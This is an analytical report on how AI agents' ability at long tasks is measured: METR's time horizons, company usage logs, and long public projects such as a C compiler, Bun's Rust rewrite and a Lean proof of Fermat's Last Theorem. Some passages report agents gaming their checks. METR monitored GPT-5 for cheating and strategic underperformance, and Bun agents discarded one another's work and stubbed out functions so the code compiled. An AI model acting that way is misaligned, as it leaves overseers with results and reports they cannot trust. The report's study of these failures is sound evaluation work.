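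In its list of limitations, METR says that agents' performance "drops substantially" when a person reviews all of their work instead of a program scoring it. A program can check whether new code produces the right output, but usually not whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions or comes with adequate tests.

In a follow-up, METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes for poor code quality and broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

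Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% chance of passing the tests on a ten-hour task. If reviewers rejected half of the passing work, only 40% of the model's attempts at that task would be usable. The usable share would not exceed 50% even on very short tasks, so the model would have no 50% horizon.

That example is too harsh. Reviewers probably reject less of the work on short tasks, and they also send back plenty of code written by people. An agent could fix many of the faults after one round of comments, and newer models may write cleaner code than the ones METR's reviewers assessed. Still, a software developer who adopts a model because of its time horizon should plan for the work of reviewing its code.

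*Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argues that the most important question about a month-long job is whether there is a "test oracle", a dependable way of telling whether the result is right. Where one exists, as when an engineer translates a program into another language and can compare the outputs, the gap between passing the tests and being useful may be small. Cotra thought that in early 2026 agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on certain extremely well-specified jobs of this sort, such as writing a compiler. METR's published horizon for the best model at the time was 12 hours, which was far too low for those jobs.

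### Which way the errors point

Some errors make models look more capable than they are, and others make them look less capable. The table lists the main errors and how correcting each would change a recent model's 50% horizon.

| Source of error | What correcting it would do | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Random error in the human times | Lower the horizon | About 30%, possibly anything from 0 to 60% (METR) |
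| Failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the curve | Lower it | Up to 35% (METR) |
| Tests that accept work a reviewer would reject | Lower it | Large, if half of passing work is unusable |
| Timed workers who don't know the code | Lower it, for comparison with experienced staff | 5 to 18 times in one small test |
| Cheating that METR's reviewers miss | Lower it | Unknown |
| Failed human attempts left out of the task times | Raise it | 28–47% (ErnestScribbler) |
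| Token limit or scaffold that holds the model back | Raise it | Depends on the model and task |
| Deliberate underperformance by the model | Raise it | Unknown |
| The particular tasks in the suite | Either | Often a factor of two (METR) |
| Timed workers who are all too fast or too slow | Either | A factor of 2.3 (ErnestScribbler) |

Random error in the human times would push strong models' horizons up, because the longest tasks in the suite include a disproportionate number whose times are too high. If a task normally takes 15 hours but the one person METR timed needed 30, METR places it among its longest tasks. Had that person finished in seven hours, the task would have landed in the middle of the range. A strong model that passes the tasks with overestimated times gets too much credit.

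A few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't fully explain the long horizons. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours.

For Opus 4.6, two of the corrections with known sizes largely offset each other. Raising the 12-hour estimate by 28–47% for the failed human attempts, then lowering the result by 30% for random error, gives about 11 to 12 hours. Using a curve that cuts the horizon by another 35% brings it down to seven or eight. These corrections may overlap, so multiplying them gives only a rough estimate. METR's confidence interval easily contains all these figures, and the choice of tasks probably matters more than any of the corrections. When METR enlarged the suite in January, it found that models' horizons changed mainly because the tasks were different and because results vary randomly between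 runs (METR, 2026).

The larger errors come from using the horizon to predict how a model will do in an ordinary job. The tidy tasks, the lenient scoring and the workers' unfamiliarity with the code all make a model look more useful than it would be in such a job. Naam compared METR-based estimates with developers' records of their own staff's use and found very large gaps in the same direction.

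One argument is that horizons understate how close models are to people, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore objects to demanding the same success rate at every length and proposes comparing models with people instead. On that measure, a model that did at least as well as people at every length would have an unlimited horizon. The post's author admits that the resulting horizons, including the 444 billion minutes (about 845,000 years) in the title, are very sensitive to the human baseline. The estimated date at which models match people was less sensitive, moving only from early to late 2026 when the author assumed stronger human workers.

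METR also has to watch for models that distort its tests. For GPT-5, it used an AI system to read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that this uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model gave METR further reassurance.

### Dependence on developers

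METR doesn't sell models, but it needs the cooperation of companies that do. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens. Anyone can pay to test a model that is on sale, but testing one before its release, or finding out how it was trained, requires the developer's permission.

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR's arrangement with Anthropic for Claude Mythos 5.2 was unpaid. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version (METR, 2026). Nothing suggests that either company changed a result. A developer would find it harder to alter a number calculated from a thousand runs than to soften the text around it, but readers can't see the drafts, so they can't check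 whether the wording was softened.

The summary also came out late. It was based on an early snapshot of the model and gives METR's observations as of 23 September, but METR published it 47 days later, on 9 November. By then METR had already released a broader report on Anthropic, which it advised readers to consult instead.

In the summary's main conclusion, METR judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one model-training task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview, rather than on a time horizon. This is still an outside judgement, but some of the evidence came from the company being assessed.

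Anthropic had more influence over what the public could see in the broader report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusually deep access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

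Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, called the redactions irresponsible and pointed out that OpenAI had published much more detailed data about its own use of AI. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a description of what speeds up its research would help competitors. But outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR says that much of it could be read in several ways. Even Cotra (2026), who is at METR, analysed the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* without having worked on the project or seen the unredacted report.

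METR's time horizons are much easier to check because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. Moss, ErnestScribbler, and Nguyen and Fithian used these to re-analyse the results, and could question the curve and the human times without needing permission from METR or a developer. Outsiders still can't examine most of the tasks, because METR keeps them private.

Many models never get a time horizon. METR says it can't promise to cover every notable release, and after the May 2026 update its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without one. The delay between a model's release and METR's figure also varies a lot. METR published its figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day OpenAI announced the model, but it didn't add Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, until February 2026.

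The gaps in METR's data probably aren't random. METR publishes a model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. The strongest models are the hardest to measure, so they are the most likely to be missing or to get only a lower bound. Developers may therefore have already surpassed the model at the highest point on METR's chart, so that point shouldn't be read as the limit of what AI can do.

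## What do records of everyday use show?

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish statistics from the logs of their coding agents. Each company still chooses what to count, and outsiders can't see the sessions. But the statistics cover a very large number of runs, including failures, so a buyer can learn much more about ordinary use from them than from a record-setting run.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

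The most direct evidence on run length is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of interactive sessions in Claude Code. It measures turns, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. A turn can still involve a person, since Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, and an approval apparently doesn't end the turn.

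The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Anthropic focused more on the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. That length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Someone who gave Claude Code 50 instructions each working day would see a turn that long about once a month.

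Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 just as this period began. The 30-hour run the company advertised was 40 times the length that only one in a thousand turns exceeded in January, and 2,400 times the length of the median turn.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that this happened because the mix of users changed as their number doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, the drop does not mean the models got worse.

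Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, and called the difference a "deployment overhang". Its best evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that something other than capability, such as users' trust, was limiting their length. Anthropic also compared the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, by then about 42 minutes, with METR's 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is much weaker evidence, because the five hours are the time a person would need. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in one hour, which isn't far from 42 minutes. Anthropic explains that the units differ, and says in a footnote that it doesn't attempt to reason across the two measures.

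Users interrupted more often as they gained experience. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let Claude act without approving each step more often, in over 40% of sessions by their 750th, compared with roughly 20% among people with fewer than 50. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop checking every action and start watching for trouble. An engineer may therefore have been watching closely during a long turn in these logs.

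About a third of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, and 17% came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped on its own, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. A user who is present can deal with any of these in a minute, but an agent that needs a password overnight may get nothing done until morning.

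Anthropic's staff needed to step in less over time. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. At more than three interventions per session, the tool was still far from working alone, and these users worked for the company that built it.

Anthropic has since published usage data on other questions. In a study of about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That figure doesn't separate long turns from many short ones. Anthropic later measured how much of its own AI research and development Claude "led", meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. That share rose from under 1%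 in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The measure doesn't include how often Claude failed or how long it worked without help.

### What people ask for

OpenAI's logs give a better idea of how large the jobs are. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) examined a random sample of 0.1% of individual Codex users. By May 2026, 70.2% of them had asked for at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% for one that would take more than eight.

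These percentages count users who made at least one such request, whether or not Codex completed it. The human times are rough estimates that a language model made from transcripts, and OpenAI describes the thresholds as "directional rather than exact".

The same study found that the heaviest 1% of Codex users inside OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day across parallel agents. By October, OpenAI's researchers each averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent work per day, and more than two thirds of them typically had at least four agents running at their daily peak. Four agents running at once could do that much work in under twelve hours, and each agent's share could consist of dozens of short runs.

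### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in publishing success rates by task length, starting in September 2026 with *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). In it, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

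OpenAI published more detailed figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Research tasks that staff delegated | Period | Success without intervention |
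|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

The hours here are human working time, as in METR's tests, and people just as easily mistake them for how long the agent ran. Fortune (2026), covering the September report, described OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour band as "successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours", though the agents may have needed only a fraction of that time. Developers also make this mistake. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, but that figure was METR's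 estimate of task length in human working time.

For the September report, an AI agent reviewed sessions and classified their outcomes, and OpenAI left out those where the outcome was uncertain. If, for example, 30 of every 100 sessions had an unclear outcome and agents succeeded in 46% of the other 70, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. It would probably be below 46%, because agents tend to be best at tasks with the clearest outcomes. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports don't form a single series.

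An AI reviewer may also accept work that a researcher wouldn't want. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. The human times used for the bands are also estimates, whereas METR timed people on most of its original tasks.

Even if every classification were right, the rise from March to October wouldn't measure model improvement alone, because staff chose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI itself warns of this. Suppose staff delegate only monitoring tasks, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving-code tasks, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47% with no change in the models. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a person doesn't prevent this, since a three-hour monitoring job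 and a three-hour coding job fall in the same band.

The choice of tasks could also bias the success rate downward. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks, and a researcher who trusts an agent more may also give it harder work of the same length. The success rate could then stay flat even as the models improve. OpenAI could separate model improvement from changes in the tasks by giving October's agents a fixed set of tasks from March.

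The doubling in the two-to-four-hour band is still too large to dismiss. A change in the mix of tasks staff delegated could explain part of it, but to explain all of it, they would have had to become much more selective while their use of agents was growing quickly. The median researcher's daily use, valued at OpenAI's list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, though EconoTimes notes that part of this increase may come from a move to more expensive models.

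More agent work doesn't necessarily mean more research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in August, but that the company hadn't shown a matching rise in scientific output. OpenAI had said that experiments per researcher hit a record high that month, though it also had much more computing power than before. According to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the November data showed that experiments per researcher had nearly stopped rising despite the surge in tokens.

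Researchers evidently find the agents valuable anyway. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. An agent that fails more than half the time can be worth having if its failures do little harm and somebody notices them.

### Does a 35% success rate fit a "research intern"?

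OpenAI's September statement that agents can do tasks of a few days seems at first inconsistent with its November figures, which show agents finishing only about a third of tasks that take four to eight hours.

The two are consistent because the intern works "under human direction", while the November figures count only successes without intervention. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents finished 35% of tasks alone and more than another 35% with help, for an overall success rate above 70%. This is a rough inference because the method changed, but agents with that success rate would be quite like an intern.

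The word "including" also makes the September claim easy to satisfy, as it doesn't require agents to succeed at most tasks of a few days. Extending the trend in OpenAI's October figures to a task of three working days, with the logistic curve that METR uses, gives about a one-in-six chance of success without help. A company could honestly say that such a system can do three-day tasks, even though it would probably fail at most of them when left alone.

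### Is METR's chart wrong about real work?

Ramez Naam argues that these records contradict METR's chart. Naam estimated one 80% horizon from OpenAI's report and another from data on Google's internal use of AI. The Google data came from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document in which Google describes the model and its test results.

Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam's extrapolation from METR's chart gives 26.7 hours for the strongest models on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. It is fairer to compare each company's data with the extrapolated horizon for the same model, which reduces the gap to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

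The 12-minute figure is plausible. Fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two success rates for October, with each placed at the geometric middle of its task-length band (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This is only a rough check, because a curve with two adjustable parameters will always fit two points, and 16 minutes is far below the shortest task in either band.

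The other side of Naam's comparison, the 26.7 hours, is weaker because METR didn't measure it. Naam converted it to METR's scale from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Progress on the two scales can speed up by different amounts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress accelerated in 2024 by 90% on the index but by 40% on METR's time horizons.

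METR's own November results allow a more direct comparison. Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of a working week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as it was for earlier models, the 80% horizon would be about seven to ten hours. Naam's 26.7 hours therefore looks about three or four times too high. But seven to ten hours is still 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the indirect conversion explains the largest ratios but not the model-matched ones.

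The 50% horizons are probably better to compare, because both companies' and METR's 80% figures depend more heavily on the shape of the curve. Forty hours is about 18 times as long as 2 hours 13 minutes.

Much of that gap could come from whose working time is being estimated. METR times people who are new to the project, and in its test of a few tasks, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who already knows the company's code, each of its hours represents more work than one of METR's. Dividing 40 hours by 5 to 18 gives 2.2 to 8 hours, and the low end is almost exactly the OpenAI figure. With so few tasks, the close match is partly luck, but it shows that METR's chart and OpenAI's logs could both be right.

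METR makes sure that a person can complete its tasks from the instructions, but in real use a researcher may ask for something impossible, leave out a detail the agent needs, or change the goal halfway through. Anthropic's data on why Claude stops suggests that vague requests and missing access are common. If OpenAI counts answering an agent's question as an intervention, a task won't count as an unaided success even when the agent was right to ask.

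Such requests particularly affect an 80% horizon. If a quarter of all requests can't succeed without help, no agent can reach 80% success at any length. The next table repeats the rough calculation from OpenAI's data with different assumptions about the share of impossible requests, and gives horizons for the remaining requests.

| Requests that can't succeed unaided | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
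|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 13 min | 16 min |
| 20% | 1 h 12 min | 4 h 8 min | 19 min | 44 min |
| 40% | 1 h 53 min | 7 h 26 min | 34 min | 2 h 25 min |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which row is closest to the truth, and the share of impossible requests may differ between long and short tasks. Even if that share is 40%, the 80% horizon in October is only about a quarter to a third of the seven to ten hours that METR's results suggest. Impossible requests can therefore greatly narrow the gap, but they probably can't close it without the other explanations.

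They weaken Naam's second argument more, that the horizon inside OpenAI is growing far more slowly than METR's chart would predict. In the first row, the 80% horizon barely changes between March and October, which supports Naam. In the second row it doubles about every six months, and in the third about every three and a half, close to the 3.6 months that METR reported in November. The 50% horizon grows quickly in every row, doubling about every five months even if no request is impossible. Changes in what staff delegate could distort all of these rates.

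**Differences between companies.** Naam had little data from Anthropic, so Anthropic's agents might be doing far better at real work than OpenAI's and Google's. That would be consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the speed-up.

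But a lead for Anthropic wouldn't explain the gap between the long and short horizons at OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra was among the models that METR found could complete week-long tasks. Grendel1209 argued that OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's data should show a large effect too, and the flat number of experiments is a reason to doubt METR's conclusion. That is a fair challenge, but the number of experiments also depends on how much computing power each researcher gets, and researchers could speed up their work by choosing better experiments without running more of them.

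Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing success rates by task length, as OpenAI has. Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude leads doesn't show these rates, because a model could lead a quarter of a company's research while failing at most of the long tasks it attempts alone.

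## What can be learned from long runs whose output is public?

Usage records cover many runs, but outsiders can't see what the agents produced. In 2026, developers published the code from several long projects, so anyone with the skill can download it, run it and look for faults, which outsiders couldn't do with Anthropic's 30-hour chat app. But the developers chose which projects to publish, and three of the four below come from Anthropic or its staff.

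### Cursor's web browser

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, announced in January 2026 that its agents had built a web browser. Chief executive Michael Truell wrote that the agents had run for a week without human intervention and that the browser "kind of works", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

Lin explained in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that a single agent is slow on complex projects, so Cursor ran hundreds at once. The agents wrote over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens. Even at ten cents per million tokens, a trillion would cost $100,000. In a piece of the same title, the software developer Willison (2026) described how the scaffold divided the work. Planner agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished.

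Programmers who looked at the published code soon objected that it didn't compile, meaning that they couldn't turn it into a program that runs. They also objected that the browser, supposedly built from scratch, relied on existing open-source libraries, including code that Servo, a browser engine written by people, uses to read web pages.

Cursor seems to have fixed the first problem within days, because Willison soon had a working window. In a post reproduced in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), he wrote that Google's homepage looked mostly correct but had unstyled buttons, a garbled tab name and a huge plus icon near the search button. The second objection is partly about wording. A browser that uses libraries, as most large programs do, can still be an achievement, but a reader who hears "from scratch" will credit the agents with other people's work.

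Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* says the company saw models fail "in predictable ways" on long tasks during the browser experiment and built a custom scaffold to deal with this. Truell's claim of a week without human intervention therefore probably describes one run, not all the work Cursor's engineers did to make such a run possible.

### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler translates code into instructions a processor can run. In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000, according to *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The 100,000-line result could compile Linux's kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. It also passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler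 test suites Carlini tried. METR had put the same model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours.

InfoQ was right to qualify the agents' independence in its headline, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026). Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks that blocked such changes.

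Carlini's most important contribution came when the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent had picked a different failing test or a different small program to compile. The kernel was one giant job, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established open-source compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow the search by compiling some of them with GCC instead. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files.

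Carlini disclosed the compiler's gaps. The compiler relied on GCC for the code Linux needs in the first stage of starting up on ordinary PC processors. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of producing a program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration video. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC does with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but the fixes often broke something else.

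Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, another widely used compiler system, examined the published code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He compared it with what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, and considered that level of work remarkable. But some of the design seemed aimed at passing the tests instead of handling C programs in general. Lattner expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suite, and thought the bugs users had reported confirmed this.

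Carlini called the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. Lattner pointed out in his review that the model had already learned from the code of LLVM and GCC in training, and wrote that it "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". He saw nothing wrong with this, since he had learned from GCC himself when he built a compiler. But given the model's training, the project tested whether agents can rebuild a well-documented kind of program, which is easier than designing a new one.

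Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but it couldn't compile any large real program. This comparison is much better evidence of progress than the jump from seven hours to 30 in 2025, because the project stayed the same.

### Bun's move to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. The following May, its creator, Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the agents, about 64 of them at peak, translated 535,496 lines in 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works for the company that sells the model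 but also knows the program best, guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner was closely involved. Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For most of the 11 days, he monitored the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong, which happened several times. Two minutes into the full translation, agents began running commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

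Bun already had a large test suite written in TypeScript, so the suite could test the Rust version as easily as the original. On one Linux system, the suite had more than 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only when it passed on all six platforms, and says that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

Even so, the translation introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke), all since fixed. In one, an agent left in a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. None of the tests exceeded the new limit, though some real projects did.

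Outsiders have confirmed parts of Sumner's account. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found an unreleased version of Bun, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version to customers. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, a reconstruction from the project's public history, counts 6,755 commits (saved sets of changes) over ten days, compared with Sumner's count of 6,778 over 11 days.

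The public history doesn't record what Sumner told the agents, and he published his account eight weeks after merging the code. The newsletter writer Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that he asked Sumner about the project in person, but Sumner didn't want to say much because US export controls had made Fable unavailable. So for some time, outsiders could read every line of the result but couldn't tell how much of the success was due to the engineer.

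### Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a proof of it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anthropic announced in September that the work had taken 11 days and about six billion output tokens. The Lean proof is 13 million lines long and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

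According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics during the run, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally encouraged the agents or commented on priorities, for example by asking them to finish a particular theorem soon.

The most useful human decision was probably the choice of scaffold. The agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform designed by the project's lead researcher and colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia lab that helped build it, describes a shared tree of mathematical statements linked by their proofs, where an agent could look up which statements still lacked a proof and choose one. The failed attempts supplied about 7% of the finished proof,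 excluding boilerplate, so the 11 days probably don't include all the work behind it.

The agents also built on other people's work, with credit, using Lean's main library of mathematics and adapting 106 files from two earlier projects. The proof follows a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, according to *FLT*, a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena. Buzzard holds a five-year grant to formalise the theorem by a more modern route. He said the result shows what formalisation can now do but teaches us nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

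Anthropic checked the proof unusually thoroughly. Prove2Me had checked each theorem separately, so the team recompiled all 29,511 outside the platform and then built them as a single project. It also ran two tools made by other people, one that confirmed the agents had proved the right statement and another that rechecked the proof with a separately written version of Lean's core.

A second checker is useful because Lean itself can have bugs, and two programs written separately are much less likely to have the same one. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 could be made to accept an invalid proof of the same theorem.

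The proof is correct, but mathematicians would find it hard to use. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude estimated that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were word-for-word copies of material elsewhere in the project. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the files needed individual repair.

In November, Anthropic described a faster repeat of the August run. With 1,000 agents and an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, it took 28.7 hours (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). This is presumably the run that Anthropic rounded to 30 hours in its introduction to the model. No researcher steered the agents this time, and they didn't have Prove2Me. But they started with a list of 60 statements that outlined the route, which the August team had to work out for itself, and 47 smaller results that the August run had already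 proved. The scaffold also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going.

### Why the checks matter so much

The compiler, Bun and Fermat agents could all check their work without asking anyone. The compiler agents used GCC and the test suites, the Bun agents used the existing tests, and the Fermat agents used Lean. When a reliable check finds a mistake, the agent can try again. Without one, even a small error rate can ruin a project of this size. If an agent got each of the 29,511 theorems right 99.99% of the time and nothing caught its mistakes, the chance that the whole proof was correct would be only about 5%.

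Agents working in parallel need a way to check separate parts of a project, as well as a verdict on the whole. Carlini's agents could always see whether the Linux kernel worked, but this didn't help 16 of them make progress until each could use GCC to test a separate group of files. Sumner's scaffold sorted about 16,000 compiler errors by file and divided them among 64 agents. In the Fermat project, the tree of statements divided the work into parts that could be checked separately.

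Cursor's browser is a harder case. Browser makers have long used public conformance tests, which check whether a browser follows the web's technical standards, and Willison had called these tests "the cheat code" for an AI building a browser. But a judge agent decided whether Cursor's browser was finished, and its opinion is a much weaker check than a test. Whatever tests the agents used, the browser still had faults that a person could see at a glance.

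Agents also tend to satisfy the check they are given, even where it differs from what people want. For example, the empty functions in Bun compiled. Lean is the strictest of the checks, but it only establishes that a proof supports its statement, and the Fermat agents sometimes wrote false intermediate statements. Other agents caught several of these before anyone tried to prove them. A mathematician can easily confirm that the final theorem says the right thing because it is one line long, but hardly any software has a complete specification that short.

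These projects are therefore good evidence about work that can be checked reliably, and weak evidence about other work. Nobody had a test for whether Bun should move to Rust. Sumner weighed Rust against C++ and a stricter style guide, and he decided when the new version was good enough to merge. METR's results on tasks that depend on judgement suggest that agents would have done much worse at those decisions. Lattner makes the same point about invention, where there is "no test suite for an idea that does not exist".

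That still leaves much valuable work, such as translating companies' old programs. People can also build a check where none exists, as Carlini did for the kernel, but this takes time. A company without good tests should include the time needed to write them when it compares its plans with Bun's 11 days.

### Eleven days for a team

None of these projects shows that a single agent can work continuously on a problem for 11 days. The table gives the size of each team and how long one agent would need just to write the same number of tokens, assuming 100 tokens per second. The Fermat costs are estimates based on Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, and they exclude everything the agents read. Including it could raise the costs substantially, since the agents in the other two projects read far more than they wrote.

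| Project | Clock time | Agents | Output tokens | Cost | Writing time for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 2 weeks | 16 | 140 million | Just under $20,000 | 16 days |
| Bun | 11 days | About 64 at peak | 690 million | About $165,000 | 80 days |
| Fermat, August | 11 days | Dozens | About 6 billion | About $240,000 for output | 1.9 years |
| Fermat, repeat | 28.7 hours | 1,000 | About 2 billion | About $80,000 for output | 7.6 months |

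A single agent would take longer than the estimate in the last column, because it would also have to read files and wait for tests. It might never finish, since no run here shows an agent staying on track for close to two years.

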